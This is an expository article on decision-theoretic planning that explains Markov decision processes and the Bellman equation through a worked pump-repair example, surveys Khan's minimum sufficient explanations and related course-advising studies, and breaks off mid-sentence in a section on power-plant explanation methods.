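# Explaining the Policies of Decision-Theoretic Planners and Correcting Their Models

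## What a decision-theoretic planner computes and how its model can be wrong

A decision-theoretic planner is a program that recommends actions when their effects are uncertain. Its builder supplies the probabilities of each action's possible outcomes and a number for how good or bad each outcome would be. The program then looks for the course of action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Earlier planners in artificial intelligence mostly searched for a sequence of steps guaranteed to reach a goal. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) describe the newer approach as an extension of that work to problems where actions can fail, information is incomplete and there may be no well-defined goal.

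Khan (2013), in *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning*, studied planners that advise undergraduates on courses, prompt people with dementia as they wash their hands, and diagnose faults in manufacturing. In each case, the person who receives the advice may know something that the model leaves out. Khan saw two obstacles to wider use. Designers repeatedly adjust the numbers in a model until its output looks right, but they still cannot verify that the model reflects what they wanted. Users get recommendations without reasons and have no way to send corrections back.

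### Markov decision processes

The standard model for such a planner is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, and a set of actions. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching each next state s′ after action a in state s. A reward function R(s, a) gives the immediate gain or loss as a number, which is negative for a loss. Many MDPs also have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives; with γ = 1, timing makes no difference. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that helps predict the next state.

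A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. To find the best one, the planner computes a value V*(s) for each state: the highest expected total reward that any policy can collect from that state onwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The equation is easiest to read from the inside out. The sum averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by probability. Adding the immediate reward gives the quantity in square brackets, called the Q-value and written Q(s, a), which is the expected total reward of taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. The maximum picks the action with the largest Q-value, and the planner recommends that action. People who ask why it recommended something are therefore in effect asking why one Q-value exceeds another.

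The equation defines V* in terms of itself, since the value of a state depends on the values of the states that come after it. Value iteration solves the equation by starting with a guess, usually zero for every state, and putting it into the right-hand side to get a better guess. It repeats this step until the values stop changing.

Listing states one by one soon becomes impractical. In a factored MDP, a state is a combination of values of several variables, and the modeller gives probabilities and rewards variable by variable. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, use the example of a network administrator who can reboot one machine at a time. In their ring-shaped network, a working machine whose neighbour also works has a 0.95 chance of still working at the next step. If the neighbour has failed, the chance drops to 0.475. A rebooted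 machine works for certain. Forty such machines make more than a trillion states, yet one small table describes every machine, and the probability of a whole next state is just a product:

$$P(x' \mid x, a) = \prod_i P(x_i' \mid u_i, a)$$

Here u_i stands for the few variables that directly influence variable i (in the ring, the machine itself and one neighbour). Rewards also split into a sum of small terms, such as the amount the administrator earns for each working machine.

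### The stalled pump

We can illustrate the arithmetic of explanation and correction with a much smaller problem. A pump has stalled in the evening, and its owner can repair or replace it.

Repair costs 10. It starts the pump with probability p = 0.9, and a started pump then runs until morning with probability q = 0.9. Replacement costs 40 and leaves a pump running in the morning with probability 0.98. A pump that runs in the morning is worth 100, and a stopped one is worth nothing. The model has two reward variables, service (100 or 0) and cost (−10 or −40). It books each of them once, in the morning, without discounting, and then the problem ends. The two Q-values are:

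- Q(Repair) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 81 − 10 = 71
- Q(Replace) = 0.98 × 100 − 40 = 98 − 40 = 58

The planner recommends Repair, by a margin of 13. Replacement earns 17 more in expected service but costs 30 more. (The product 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is an occupancy frequency, the expected number of times that a policy visits a state, in this case the state of a running pump in the morning.)

Value iteration computes the same figures in stages. After a repair, the night has two possible states: the pump has started, or it is still stalled. A replacement leads directly to a morning state. The first sweep gives values only to the morning states. After a repair, a running pump is worth 90 and a stopped one −10; after a replacement, they are worth 60 and −40. Each later sweep carries these values one step further back.

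| Sweep | Night, pump started | Night, still stalled | Q(Repair) | Q(Replace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | −10 | 0 | 58 |
| 3 | 80 | −10 | 71 | 58 |

A fourth sweep changes nothing, so the program stops.

### Where an error can sit

People supply all the inputs to this calculation, either by estimating them from records or by writing them down from experience. Khan gives two reasons why a system that advises people often can't learn from its own mistakes through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trying actions and recording what happens. Trying inferior actions is unacceptable in most domains. And if users distrust a recommendation and never act on it, the system never gets the data that would show whether it was bad.

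The transition probabilities are the obvious place to look for errors because, as Khan notes, the data behind them may be insufficient or may not represent the actual problem. Suppose that p = 0.9 comes from a workshop log. The calculation is the same whether the log shows 9 successes in 10 repairs or 900 in 1,000, because the MDP holds only the estimate and no record of how reliable it is. Or suppose that the log covers new pumps, while this one is old and has a true p of 0.7. Repair is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 53, and Replace would have been the better advice. A smaller error may not change which action is best. With a true p of 0.8, Repair is worth 62 and is still better than Replace. A reviewer who looks only at recommendations will therefore miss some model errors that leave the recommendation correct.

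Rewards can be wrong even when every prediction is accurate. Suppose a stopped pump lets a cellar flood, causing damage of 100 that the modeller forgot to include. Including it lowers the Q-value of Repair from 71 to 52, because Repair leaves the pump stopped with probability 0.19. Replace leaves it stopped with probability 0.02, so its Q-value falls only from 58 to 56, and Replace becomes the better action. The horizon, which is how far ahead the model counts rewards, may also be wrong. The pump problem ends in the morning, so the model leaves out whatever a new pump would be worth next month. Boutilier and colleagues call discounting a simple and elegant way to keep long-run totals finite, but add that a modeller should verify that it suits the problem.

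A missing variable is harder to spot because every number in the model can still be correct. Suppose pumps stall for two reasons. In 80% of cases the filter has clogged, and a repair always works. In the other 20% a bearing has worn out, and a repair works half the time. The average success rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which matches the model's p, although no individual pump has a 0.9 chance of being fixed. Repair is worth 80 with a clogged filter but only 35 with a worn bearing. Replace is worth 58, so a mechanic who can see that the bearing is worn would be right to overrule the planner. Knowing the cause every time would raise the expected result from 71 to 75.6.

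When a model violates the Markov assumption, the modeller can fix it by enlarging the state. Boutilier and colleagues stress that the assumption applies to a model, not to the system it describes. For example, if three repairs in the past month make another failure more likely, the modeller can restore the assumption by adding the number of recent repairs to the state. The same method works for rewards that depend on a deadline or on how long something has waited. However, it increases the number of states and makes the model clumsier.

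If the variable is in the model but nobody can observe it directly, the model is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The planner then works with a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it as observations come in. Boutilier and colleagues point out that one can treat a POMDP as an ordinary MDP whose states are these beliefs. If the owner believes with probability b that the bearing has worn out, Repair is worth 80 − 45b, and the advice switches to Replace once b passes about 0.49. An explanation may then have to cover the belief as well as the outcomes, a problem that Khan left for future research. The handwashing planner he studied was originally a POMDP, and he turned it into an MDP by assuming that every state is observable.

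The solver can recommend the wrong action even when the model is correct. A program that stops value iteration after two sweeps would recommend replacing the pump, because the benefit of a repair has not yet propagated back to the values for the evening. There is no need to stop early on a problem this small, but exact solutions can be impractical for large ones. Typical exact solvers keep a value for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Guestrin and colleagues therefore approximate the value function by a weighted sum of simpler functions, each of which depends on only a few variables, and report experiments on problems with more than 10^40 states. The planner then compares approximate Q-values and may misorder two actions whose values are close. Guestrin and colleagues also describe how to compute a bound on the quality of the resulting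 policy from how badly the approximate values violate the Bellman equation. This bound is a safeguard against solver error, but it cannot show whether the model has the right value for p, such as 0.9 rather than 0.7.

The wrong p, the forgotten flood and the unseen bearing each make the planner recommend Repair when Replace is better. A reviewer who sees only that recommendation can't tell which of the three to correct.

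### Why a trace of the calculation does not help

The natural way to explain a system's conclusion to a reviewer is to show the steps in its reasoning, as early expert systems did. When MYCIN, a medical diagnosis program of the 1970s built from if-then rules, asked for a piece of information, the user could ask why, and the program would display the rule that needed the information and the conclusion the rule could lead to. This was useful to the people who maintained such systems. Southwick, in a review of explanation techniques, writes that a system's designer has to be able to trace the deductive path to find and correct invalid inferences. In a rule-based system like MYCIN, each rule is both a claim about medicine and a step in the deduction, so a list of the steps is also a list of the claims that might be false.

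The calculation for an MDP lacks this property. Its trace for the pump would be the three sweeps of value iteration, which multiply, add and take the larger number. Every line is correct, but a reviewer can't tell from 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (−10) = 71 that the 0.9 came from the wrong pumps. Khan argues that experts need to see which parts of the input led to the recommendation. In his view, they don't need to check the laws of probability or the principle of maximum expected utility, which give the right result if coded properly. The trace for a realistic problem would also be very long, as Khan's course-advising model has 117.4 million states.

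Approximate solvers are a partial exception, as Khan acknowledges. Their calculations are open to doubt, so the expert may need evidence that the approximation has not spoiled the result. Even then, the expert would probably learn more from a bound on the error than from a long record of the arithmetic.

Researchers working on expert systems also criticised traces, which could be far too long and gave no justification for the rules themselves. Xplain, a later system, kept a separate store of domain knowledge from which to justify its decisions. NEOMYCIN, an extension of MYCIN, required its designers to label the phases of the reasoning so that an explanation could mention the goal behind a rule. Wick and Thompson (1992) objected in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* that existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. They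 proposed that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add further knowledge of the domain.

An explanation of this sort is a reconstruction, a justification constructed from the conclusion that may have little to do with how the system reached it. For the pump, a reconstructed explanation might be that a sensible mechanic tries the cheap remedy first. Most people would accept this maxim, but it doesn't depend on p, q or the value of service, and it would sound just as good if p were 0.7. An explanation that follows the planner's reasoning would include the probabilities and costs: a repair leaves the pump running in the morning 81 times in 100 at a cost of 10, while a replacement does so 98 times in 100 at a cost of 40. A mechanic who has seen old pumps fail overnight can then object to the 81. Khan therefore considers reconstructed explanations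 unsuitable for experts who are debugging a system, and mentions that they are also called "white lies".

An explanation can follow the planner's reasoning without printing all of it, no matter when the explanation is made. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers, Saulières (2026) uses the common distinction between intrinsic explanations, where the policy is readable by design (a set of rules, for example), and post-hoc ones, which a method generates after the learning phase. The statement about 81 mornings in 100 is likewise post hoc, since it appears only after the planner has finished, but it is still faithful to the planner because it uses the planner's own probabilities.

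### The expert who checks and the user who decides

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends partly on who asks for it. An expert reviewing the model wants to find out whether it is right, while the owner of a stalled pump wants to know whether to follow the advice tonight. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) divides the audience into end users, domain designers who build the model, and algorithm designers who write the solver. Under this division, explanations of the algorithm's inner steps serve algorithm designers, while the other two groups need explanations in terms of the model. An end user's own model may also differ from the planner's, which calls for separate treatment.

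The reviewing expert knows about pumps, courses or handwashing, and may never have heard of an MDP. Khan does not assume that such experts know probability theory, but he does treat their choices as the correct behaviour, which the system should reproduce. That is a strong assumption, since mechanics are sometimes wrong about pumps. Given that assumption, an explanation must describe what is in the model in terms the expert can dispute, and must cover enough of it that the expert has a chance of noticing an error.

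A user, by contrast, usually cannot change the model. He can only accept or refuse one recommendation, and he may not have time for a complete justification. He may most need some indication of what the model leaves out. A pump owner who learns that the recommendation is based on an average over all stalled pumps, and who can hear the bearing grinding, has a good reason to refuse it.

An explanation can also get users to agree without helping them decide. Khan designed his explanations for a rational decision-maker who wants to understand the choice. He warns that if acceptance were the main purpose, explanations could exploit known cognitive biases. They could mention the system's confidence to give a sense of security, set the recommended action beside extreme alternatives, add irrelevant information, or rescale the rewards so that bad outcomes appear as small gains. In the pump example,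 adding 40 to the cost variable turns the two bills of −10 and −40 into +30 and 0. The Q-values become 111 and 98, so the margin is still 13 and the recommendation is the same, but no outcome looks like a loss any more. More owners might well agree to the repair, but their agreement would not be evidence that p is 0.9. If p is really 0.7, they should replace the pump, and the rescaling makes them more likely to repair it instead.

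## Justifying an action by the outcomes it is expected to produce

A pump owner who is told that a repair leaves the pump running in the morning 81 times in 100 can dispute that statement. Writing such statements by hand is impractical for a planner with many users, so a program has to compute the figures from the model and choose which ones to print. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) describes a method that does this for any factored MDP, which Khan later included in his thesis. The program computes how often each rewarded outcome should occur, finds the smallest set of outcomes that proves the recommended action is better than every other, and prints one sentence about each outcome in that set.

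### Occupancy frequencies

For a policy π that starts in state s₀, the occupancy frequency λ of each state s′, or the expected number of visits to it, satisfies this recurrence:

$$\lambda^{\pi}_{s_0}(s') = \delta(s', s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, \lambda^{\pi}_{s_0}(s)$$

The term δ(s′, s₀) is 1 if s′ is the starting state and 0 otherwise, so it counts the initial visit. The sum adds the visits that come from other states, multiplying the frequency of each possible previous state by the probability of moving from there to s′.

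If the owner repairs the pump, the evening state has a frequency of 1. The started state then gets 0.9 and the still-stalled state 0.1. A running pump in the morning gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a stopped one gets 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. Value iteration carried rewards backwards from the morning to the evening, whereas this calculation carries visits forwards. The two agree because the value of a policy equals the sum of each state's frequency multiplied by its reward:

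$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{s} \lambda^{\pi}_{s_0}(s)\, R(s, \pi(s))$$

For Repair this gives 0.81 × 90 + 0.19 × (−10) = 71, as before. This form is useful in an explanation because each product separates a prediction from a preference. A mechanic probably has no opinion about a Q-value of 71, but he knows roughly how many repaired pumps last through the night.

A sum over individual states would have 117.4 million products in Khan's course-advising model. Khan and his co-authors therefore group states into scenarios, where a scenario is the set of all states that share certain variable values, and its frequency is the sum of theirs. They need only one scenario for each value r of each reward variable R:

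$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{R} \sum_{r} \lambda^{\pi}_{s_0}(sc_{R=r})\, r$$

This reduces the course-advising sum to four terms. The pump's sum also has four terms, two for the values of service (100 or 0) and two for the values of cost (−10 or −40). For Repair, the sum is 0.81 × 100 + 0.19 × 0 + 1 × (−10) + 0 × (−40) = 71.

### Three sentence templates

Each sentence in the explanation comes from a template with gaps for the action, the scenario and its frequency. The program chooses a template by comparing the recommended action's frequency with those of the other actions.

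| Template | Condition | Sentence, in outline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recommended action has the highest (or lowest) frequency by a significant margin | *Action* is the only one likely to lead to *scenario* about *λ* times, higher (or lower) than any other |
| 2 | It has the highest (or lowest) frequency, but by a smaller margin | *Action* is likely to lead to *scenario* about *λ* times, as high (or low) as any other |
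| 3 | Neither condition holds | *Action* is likely to lead to *scenario* about *λ* times |

In the implementation, a significant margin meant twice the next highest frequency, and designers can change that for their own domain. They don't have to write any text, but they must give variables meaningful names because these names appear in the sentences. All three templates include the word "likely" whatever the frequency, so an outcome with a frequency of 0.05 would still be described as "likely".

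True sentences of this kind can support the wrong action. In *Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs*, an earlier version of the work, Khan, Poupart and Black ranked similar templates by how convincing they should be. Templates about reaching several high rewards immediately came first, followed by those about several high rewards later, a single one immediately, and a single one later. The method did not test whether the sentences together formed a proof. In the pump example, replacement has the highest probability of a running pump, 98%. A program could correctly state that probability as a reason to choose Replace, even though Replace is the worse action.

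### The minimum sufficient explanation

The 2009 paper solved this problem with two requirements. An explanation is sufficient if its terms alone prove the recommended action optimal, and it is minimal if no smaller set of terms would prove this. An explanation that meets both requirements is a minimum sufficient explanation (MSE). Sufficiency mainly helps designers who are debugging a model, while minimality helps users who want to read as little as possible. Khan and his co-authors let designers relax either requirement to suit the audience.

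To test sufficiency, the program has to decide what to assume about the terms it leaves out. It assumes the worst: an omitted scenario keeps its frequency but receives the lowest reward that its reward variable can take. Khan, Poupart and Black, in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, a shorter restatement of the method, give the clearest version of the formula. If E is the set of terms in the explanation, the expected reward it guarantees is:

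$$V_E = \sum_{i \in E} \lambda_i\, r_i + \sum_{j \notin E} \lambda_j\, r_j^{\min}$$

The explanation is sufficient if V_E is greater than Q(s₀, a) for every other action a.

The proof needs the second sum, which assumes the worst case for the omitted terms. If the program ignored those terms instead, it could justify Repair by its running-pump term alone, which is worth 81 and exceeds Replace's Q-value of 58, and leave cost out of the explanation. But it could also wrongly conclude that Replace is best, because Replace's running-pump term is worth 98 and Repair's Q-value is 71. Under the worst-case assumption, the total for Replace can never exceed 58, which is less than 71, so no set of terms can justify it.

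The full algorithm has five steps:

1. For each value of each reward variable, read from the reward function which states receive it. These states form one scenario.
2. Compute the occupancy frequency of every scenario for every available action.
3. For each scenario, compute its term λr and the worst-case amount λr_min that replaces the term if the explanation omits it. The difference, λ(r − r_min), is the gain from including the term.
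4. Sort the terms by gain and add them to the explanation, largest first, until V_E exceeds the Q-value of the second-best action.
5. Choose a template for each term in the explanation and fill it in.

Taking the largest gains first produces the smallest possible set, because no other set with the same number of terms can have a larger total gain. Almost all the computing time goes into step 2, which solves a system of linear equations. In the worst case, the time grows with the cube of the number of states. Khan's implementation usually avoids this by exploiting independence between variables and by storing states with identical values together.

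For the pump, the terms for Repair are:

| Term | Frequency | Contribution if included | Contribution if omitted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump running (service 100) | 0.81 | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| Repair bill (cost −10) | 1 | −10 | −40 | 30 |
| Pump stopped (service 0) | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement bill (cost −40) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no terms included, the guarantee is −40. The running-pump term raises it to 81 − 40 = 41. The 40 is subtracted because a reader who knows nothing about the repair bill has to allow for the larger one. Since 41 is still below 58, the repair-bill term is added too, which raises the guarantee to 81 − 10 = 71. This is above 58, so the explanation has two terms.

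The stopping line of the thesis's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, so implementers should follow the text instead. A program written from that line would stop after the first term, before it had proved anything. The papers also write the condition for an MSE as "greater than" in some places and "greater than or equal to" in others. Only the second version covers ties, because when two actions have equal Q-values, even the full set of terms cannot satisfy a strict inequality. Khan's statement that an MSE always exists, since in the worst case it can include every term, therefore requires the second version.

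Khan and his co-authors also prove that the MSE stays the same if a designer adds a constant to all the rewards or multiplies them all by a positive number. Neither change affects the optimal policy, so neither should affect the reasons for it. A constant added to both r and r_min cancels out of the gain, and it raises the guarantee and every Q-value by the same amount. The printed proof contains a stray factor of r in a sum of frequencies, but the result still holds. In the earlier misleading version of the pump model, where the bills of −10 and −40 became +30 and 0, the running-pump term alone guarantees 81, less than the 98 for Replace. The two terms together guarantee 111, which exceeds 98, so the program selects the same two terms as before.

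The proof requires the frequencies to have the same total under every policy, as they do when the horizon is fixed. In a problem that ends when the agent reaches a goal, a bonus for every step would reward delay and might change the policy.

### What an expert can and cannot see in it

Applied literally to the pump, the templates produce two slightly awkward sentences. The first is that Repair is likely to lead to a running pump in the morning about 0.81 times, which is as low as any other action. The second is that Repair is the only action likely to lead to a bill of 10 about once, which is higher than any other action. The first sentence is in a sense an argument against the repair, since replacement does better on service and Repair wins only because it is so much cheaper. With only two actions, every frequency is the highest, the lowest or a tie, so the program never needs the third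 template.

The sentences leave out the reward values and the Q-value of the second-best action, so the owner can't check that 71 exceeds 58 and has to trust the program's verification of the proof. A designer could fix this by printing the rewards as well.

Even so, the explanation displays 0.81, the figure most worth challenging. A mechanic who knows that old pumps start after a repair only 70% of the time would expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Repair is better than Replace only while the expected frequency of success is above 0.68, because 100 × 0.68 − 10 = 58, so his objection would change the advice. A program could easily print 0.68 beside 0.81 so that the mechanic would know whether his disagreement mattered. However, 0.81 is the product of p and q, so rejecting it does not identify which of the two is wrong.

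A missing variable is harder to find this way. If the mechanic can hear that the bearing has worn out, he will put the probability of a running pump at only 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and object that 0.81 is far too high. He is right about this pump, but 0.81 is the correct average over all stalled pumps, so lowering it would make the model worse for the others. The model needs a variable for the cause of the stall instead.

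An MSE gives even less help with the forgotten flood. The modeller undervalued the stopped pump, which has a frequency of 0.19, but the explanation doesn't mention that outcome. By the definition of gain, the lowest value of a reward variable always has a gain of zero, so the algorithm never needs to include it. Khan and his co-authors suggest that information about dead ends is implicit in an MSE, because an optimal action should have a low frequency of reaching them. In the pump's explanation, readers can find that information only if they subtract 0.81 from 1 and consider what the remainder represents. For an expert who is checking the rewards, it would be better to relax minimality and print all four terms, because an owner who read that the pump would be stopped with a frequency of 0.19 might well think of the cellar flooding.

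Even a complete list of terms can't show that the model is right. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the method uses only the model, so it can show why an action is best under the specified transition and reward functions but can't justify those functions.

### Explanation sizes and run times

Khan and his co-authors generated explanations for two models. The course-advising planner recommends two of seven elective courses in each of three terms. The goal is for the student to pass six electives and cover three subject areas. The planner's transition probabilities come from the records of 14,000 University of Waterloo undergraduates. The handwashing planner covers 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.95. A caregiver or nurse reads its explanations to judge whether a prompt makes sense.

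| | Course advising | Handwashing |
|---|---|---|
| States in the model | 117.4 million | 207,360 |
| Possible terms | 4 | 19 |
| Explanations generated | 182 | 382 |
| Terms needed (number of cases) | 1 (134), 2 (48) | 2 (142), 3 (94), 4 (119), 5 (2), 6 (25) |
| Time per explanation | about 1 second | about 4 seconds |

The times come from a laptop of the period and exclude finding the optimal policy and the second-best action, which the researchers did in advance. Course advising was faster despite having far more states because its reward function is simpler.

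The explanation sizes for course advising are weak evidence that explanations can be short. The model has two reward variables with two values each, and the lower value of each variable has zero gain, so no explanation could need more than two of the four terms (ties aside). The handwashing result is better evidence because, by the same reasoning, as many as 16 of its terms could have mattered, but no explanation needed more than six.

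Khan expected explanations to be longer when the best two actions are close in value, and on average the results agree. In course advising, the second-best action was worth 46% of the best when one term was enough and 81% when two were necessary. In handwashing, the average rose unevenly from 51% for two terms to 69% for six. But a short explanation doesn't always mean that the best action is far ahead. If we correct the pump's p to 0.7, the planner recommends Replace by a margin of only 5, yet one sentence is enough because the running-pump term alone guarantees 98 − 40 = 58, against 53 for Repair. The original recommendation needed two sentences, although its margin was 13.

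The handwashing explanations also show how hard a discounted frequency is to interpret. One of them justifies doing nothing for now partly because this leads to a state without a prompt about 12.71 times. This is a discounted count, in which 100 steps add up to only about 19.9, but a caregiver would naturally read it as a number of steps. Khan suggests thinking of discounting as a chance that the process ends at each step, which would be 5% in this model. Frequencies below 1 are ambiguous too, because they combine probability with delay. A single visit with a 70% chance of happening at once has a frequency of 0.70, and a visit that is certain to happen seven steps later has almost the same frequency. A caregiver who disputes the figure may therefore disagree with the probability or with the delay.

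### The study with students and advisors

The researchers then tested the course-advising explanations on 37 computer science students at Waterloo. Each student saw five recommendations, three with explanations written by the program and two with explanations written by human advisors. This produced 111 responses to the program's explanations.

In 65 of the 111 cases (59%), the student could understand the explanation without further information. Most of those who wanted more asked either for the frequencies of other actions, for comparison, or for details of how the researchers had computed the transition probabilities. Students believed the explanation was accurate in 84 cases (76%), and in 79 (71%) they said it gave them extra information that helped them decide. A few wanted to know the sample size behind the figures. The method can't supply this, because a transition probability doesn't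 show how many observations it was estimated from.

Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in 9 of them. Most of the other disagreements came from something the model ignored. More generally, students wanted the model to consider their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of the courses. The remaining disagreements are more useful for improving the model than the 9 reversals, since they identify variables to add.

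The students also compared the program's explanations with those of the advisors:

| | Both together | Advisor's only | Program's only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most convincing | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Most trustworthy | 46% | 38% | 16% |

Of the 37 students, 24 also found the advisors' explanations easier to understand. This is not surprising, as an advisor can talk about courses and careers while the templates are the same for every domain. Still, 89% of the students said they would use the system before meeting an advisor, and 70% said they would use it afterwards.

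The undergraduate advisors who reviewed the explanations considered the transition probabilities a useful way to validate or correct their own impressions of which courses were hard. An expert who sees an unexpected probability may therefore revise their own opinion instead of correcting the model. That is sensible if the probability comes from 14,000 student records, but it would be a mistake if the data described the wrong students.

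These results don't show that readers can detect an error, because the researchers did not plant wrong recommendations or probabilities among the explanations. The 84 ratings of "accurate" mean only that the student believed the explanation. Most students can't independently check whether 0.86 is the right frequency for completing six courses. The 9 reversals are evidence of persuasion, which would be a bad result if the students' first choices had been better. No group saw recommendations without explanations, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of reconsidering the choice. The 111 responses came from 37 people in one department, which makes the percentages less precise than the total suggests. The study covered only course advising, so it provides no evidence about caregivers.

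A direct test would ask people to judge recommendations, some of which are wrong for them. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* describes a later test of this kind, in which users had to decide whether the planner's solution was the best available for a given preference or whether they would prefer another.

### Explanations designed to convince

Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith, at the University of Kentucky, also built a course adviser, with about 2,400 states, which they describe in *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes*. They distinguish an explanation, in which both parties accept a claim and discuss why it is true, from an argument, in which one party tries to convince the other. Their system produces arguments, and they contrast its "most convincing" approach with Khan's, which they call "most coverage"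 because it accounts for a minimum amount of expected reward.

The system's argument from the model is about the next decision. Dodson and his co-authors believed that students care more about the near future than an MDP does, and reason badly with probabilities. The program therefore computes the value of taking action a₁ now and a₂ next, and following the policy π after that:

$$V_2^{\pi}(s,a_1,a_2) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_1)\Big[R(s') + \gamma \sum_{s''} P(s'' \mid s',a_2)\,V^{\pi}(s'')\Big]$$

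For each possible next course, the program compares the value of taking the recommended course first with the value of taking each alternative first. It counts the alternatives that would be better preparation and mentions the next courses with the lowest counts. In the paper's example, the program recommends Program Design and Problem Solving. No alternative prepares a student better for Software Engineering or Discrete Mathematics, so the printed paragraph describes the recommended course as the best preparation for both. One alternative would be better preparation for Algorithm Design and Analysis. There the paragraph states only that the recommended course will prepare the student, which is true but leaves out an unfavourable comparison that an expert would want to see.

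A second argument uses the grades of past students. The database has 2,693 grades from 955 students, and the program looks for groups who did better than average in the recommended course. In a made-up example, 300 of 650 students earned a good grade in the recommended course, compared with 130 of the 200 who had done well in introductory programming. The program would then tell a student with a good programming grade that a good grade in the recommended course is more likely. Such records could be very useful for checking a model. A mechanic who saw the counts behind p = 0.9 might notice that they all came from new pumps. But the Kentucky program leaves out the counts and selects the most convincing statistics, so unfavourable records are the least likely to appear.

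It also replaces probabilities with words: "very likely" above 0.8, "likely" from 0.5 to 0.8, "unlikely" from 0.2 to 0.5, and "very unlikely" below 0.2. The researchers chose an ordered scale because people agree fairly well on the order of such phrases, even though they attach quite different numbers to them. A running pump is "very likely" after both a repair (0.81) and a replacement (0.98), so the owner can't see what the extra 30 would buy. The advice should change at 0.68, which falls within "likely". A mechanic who expected 0.63 could therefore agree with a program that had computed 0.75, and the error would go unnoticed.

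The method also has a narrower range than Khan's. Dodson and his co-authors claim domain independence only for problems without negative rewards, because positive and negative rewards can cancel within the two-step comparison. If the comparison does not favour the recommended action, the program instead states that the action has the greatest expected reward. The pump problem has negative costs and no second decision, so the argument about preparing for the next action would not apply.

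Khan reports that the Kentucky researchers compared their natural-language explanations with his in a user study, and that users were more accepting of theirs. *An english-language argumentation interface for explanation generation with Markov decision processes* (Dodson, Mattei and colleagues, 2013) states that the natural language is meant to build trust between the user and the system. Acceptance is a reasonable measure of trust, but it doesn't measure whether readers noticed more errors, which Khan's explanations were meant to help them do.

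In a separate survey, reported in *Lessons Learned from Development of a Software Tool to Support Academic Advising*, Mattei, Dodson and colleagues showed the system's advice for two fictional students to 65 students in computer science courses, 130 in psychology courses and 10 advisors. About three-quarters of the computer science group and 80% of the psychology group considered past students' results, preparation for later courses, or both important in their own decisions. Fewer than 8% of the computer science group, and nobody in the psychology group, wanted more numbers and statistics. Many readers will therefore not ask for the figures an expert needs to check the model.

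The advisors gave the advice a median rating of 4 out of 5 for correctness and 3 out of 5 for clarity. They rated it lower for the fictional student who was struggling, because the system could not discuss a change of major. None of the displayed probabilities was wrong, but the MDP lacked this action, and the advisors noticed because they knew what a good advisor would do in that situation.

### Checking the wording against the model

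The two approaches can be combined, because choosing the facts and choosing the words are separate steps. Khan and colleagues expected designers to turn the generic output into something friendlier for each domain, such as a graphical display. Today a language model could do this by rewriting the two stiff sentences about the pump as a short paragraph. But the fluent text may contain a reason that played no part in the calculation, like the earlier maxim about trying the cheap remedy first.

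An MSE is a short list of scenarios and frequencies, so a program can check such a paragraph against it. The program can confirm that each number in the text matches the list and that each comparison agrees with the frequencies of the other actions. It should also check for omissions. If the rewritten paragraph drops the repair bill, for example, the remaining term guarantees only 41 and the text no longer proves that Repair is better. Any reason that doesn't correspond to a term must be removed.

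Vague phrases are harder to deal with. "Repair is much cheaper and almost as reliable" contains no false number, but a repaired pump is stopped 19 mornings in 100 and a replaced one only 2. Whether the repair is "almost as reliable" depends on what a stopped pump costs the owner, so whoever writes the phrase is making that judgement for him. It is safer for ordinary code to insert every frequency and comparison, as the templates do, and for the language model to write only the text around them. The owner would then read that the pump should be running 81 mornings in 100 after a repair and 98 after a replacement, and could decide whether the difference was small.

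## Identifying the variables that caused the recommendation

A minimum sufficient explanation describes what should happen after the recommended action. It doesn't show which facts about this pump led to the recommendation, or which of the model's numbers the recommendation depends on. A program can look for both by changing one input at a time and checking whether the recommendation changes.

### The relevant variable in a power plant

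An early version of this idea comes from work on power plants in Mexico. *An Intelligent Assistant for Power Plants based on Factored MDPs*, by Reyes, Spaan and Sucar, describes AsistO, a program that recommends valve movements when a disturbance upsets a steam generator. It learned its factored MDP by trying random actions in a plant simulator. The state variables include the pressure in the steam drum (a tank of water and steam), the flows of steam and feed water, and the electricity generated. A finely divided version of the model had 15,200 states and took about 14 minutes to solve.

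In *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues first had an expert write the explanations for a related training assistant. Each one gave the recommended action, a reason in words, and a diagram of the plant with one variable highlighted. For example, the diagram for the advice to close the feed-water valve highlighted generation, because the plant was not generating. Each explanation centred on its highlighted variable, so the researchers looked for a way to compute from the MDP which variable to highlight.

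Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008), in *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, propose two rules. Both take the current state s and change the value of one variable X while holding the others fixed, which gives a set of neighbouring states N_X(s). The utility-based rule measures how far the value moves:

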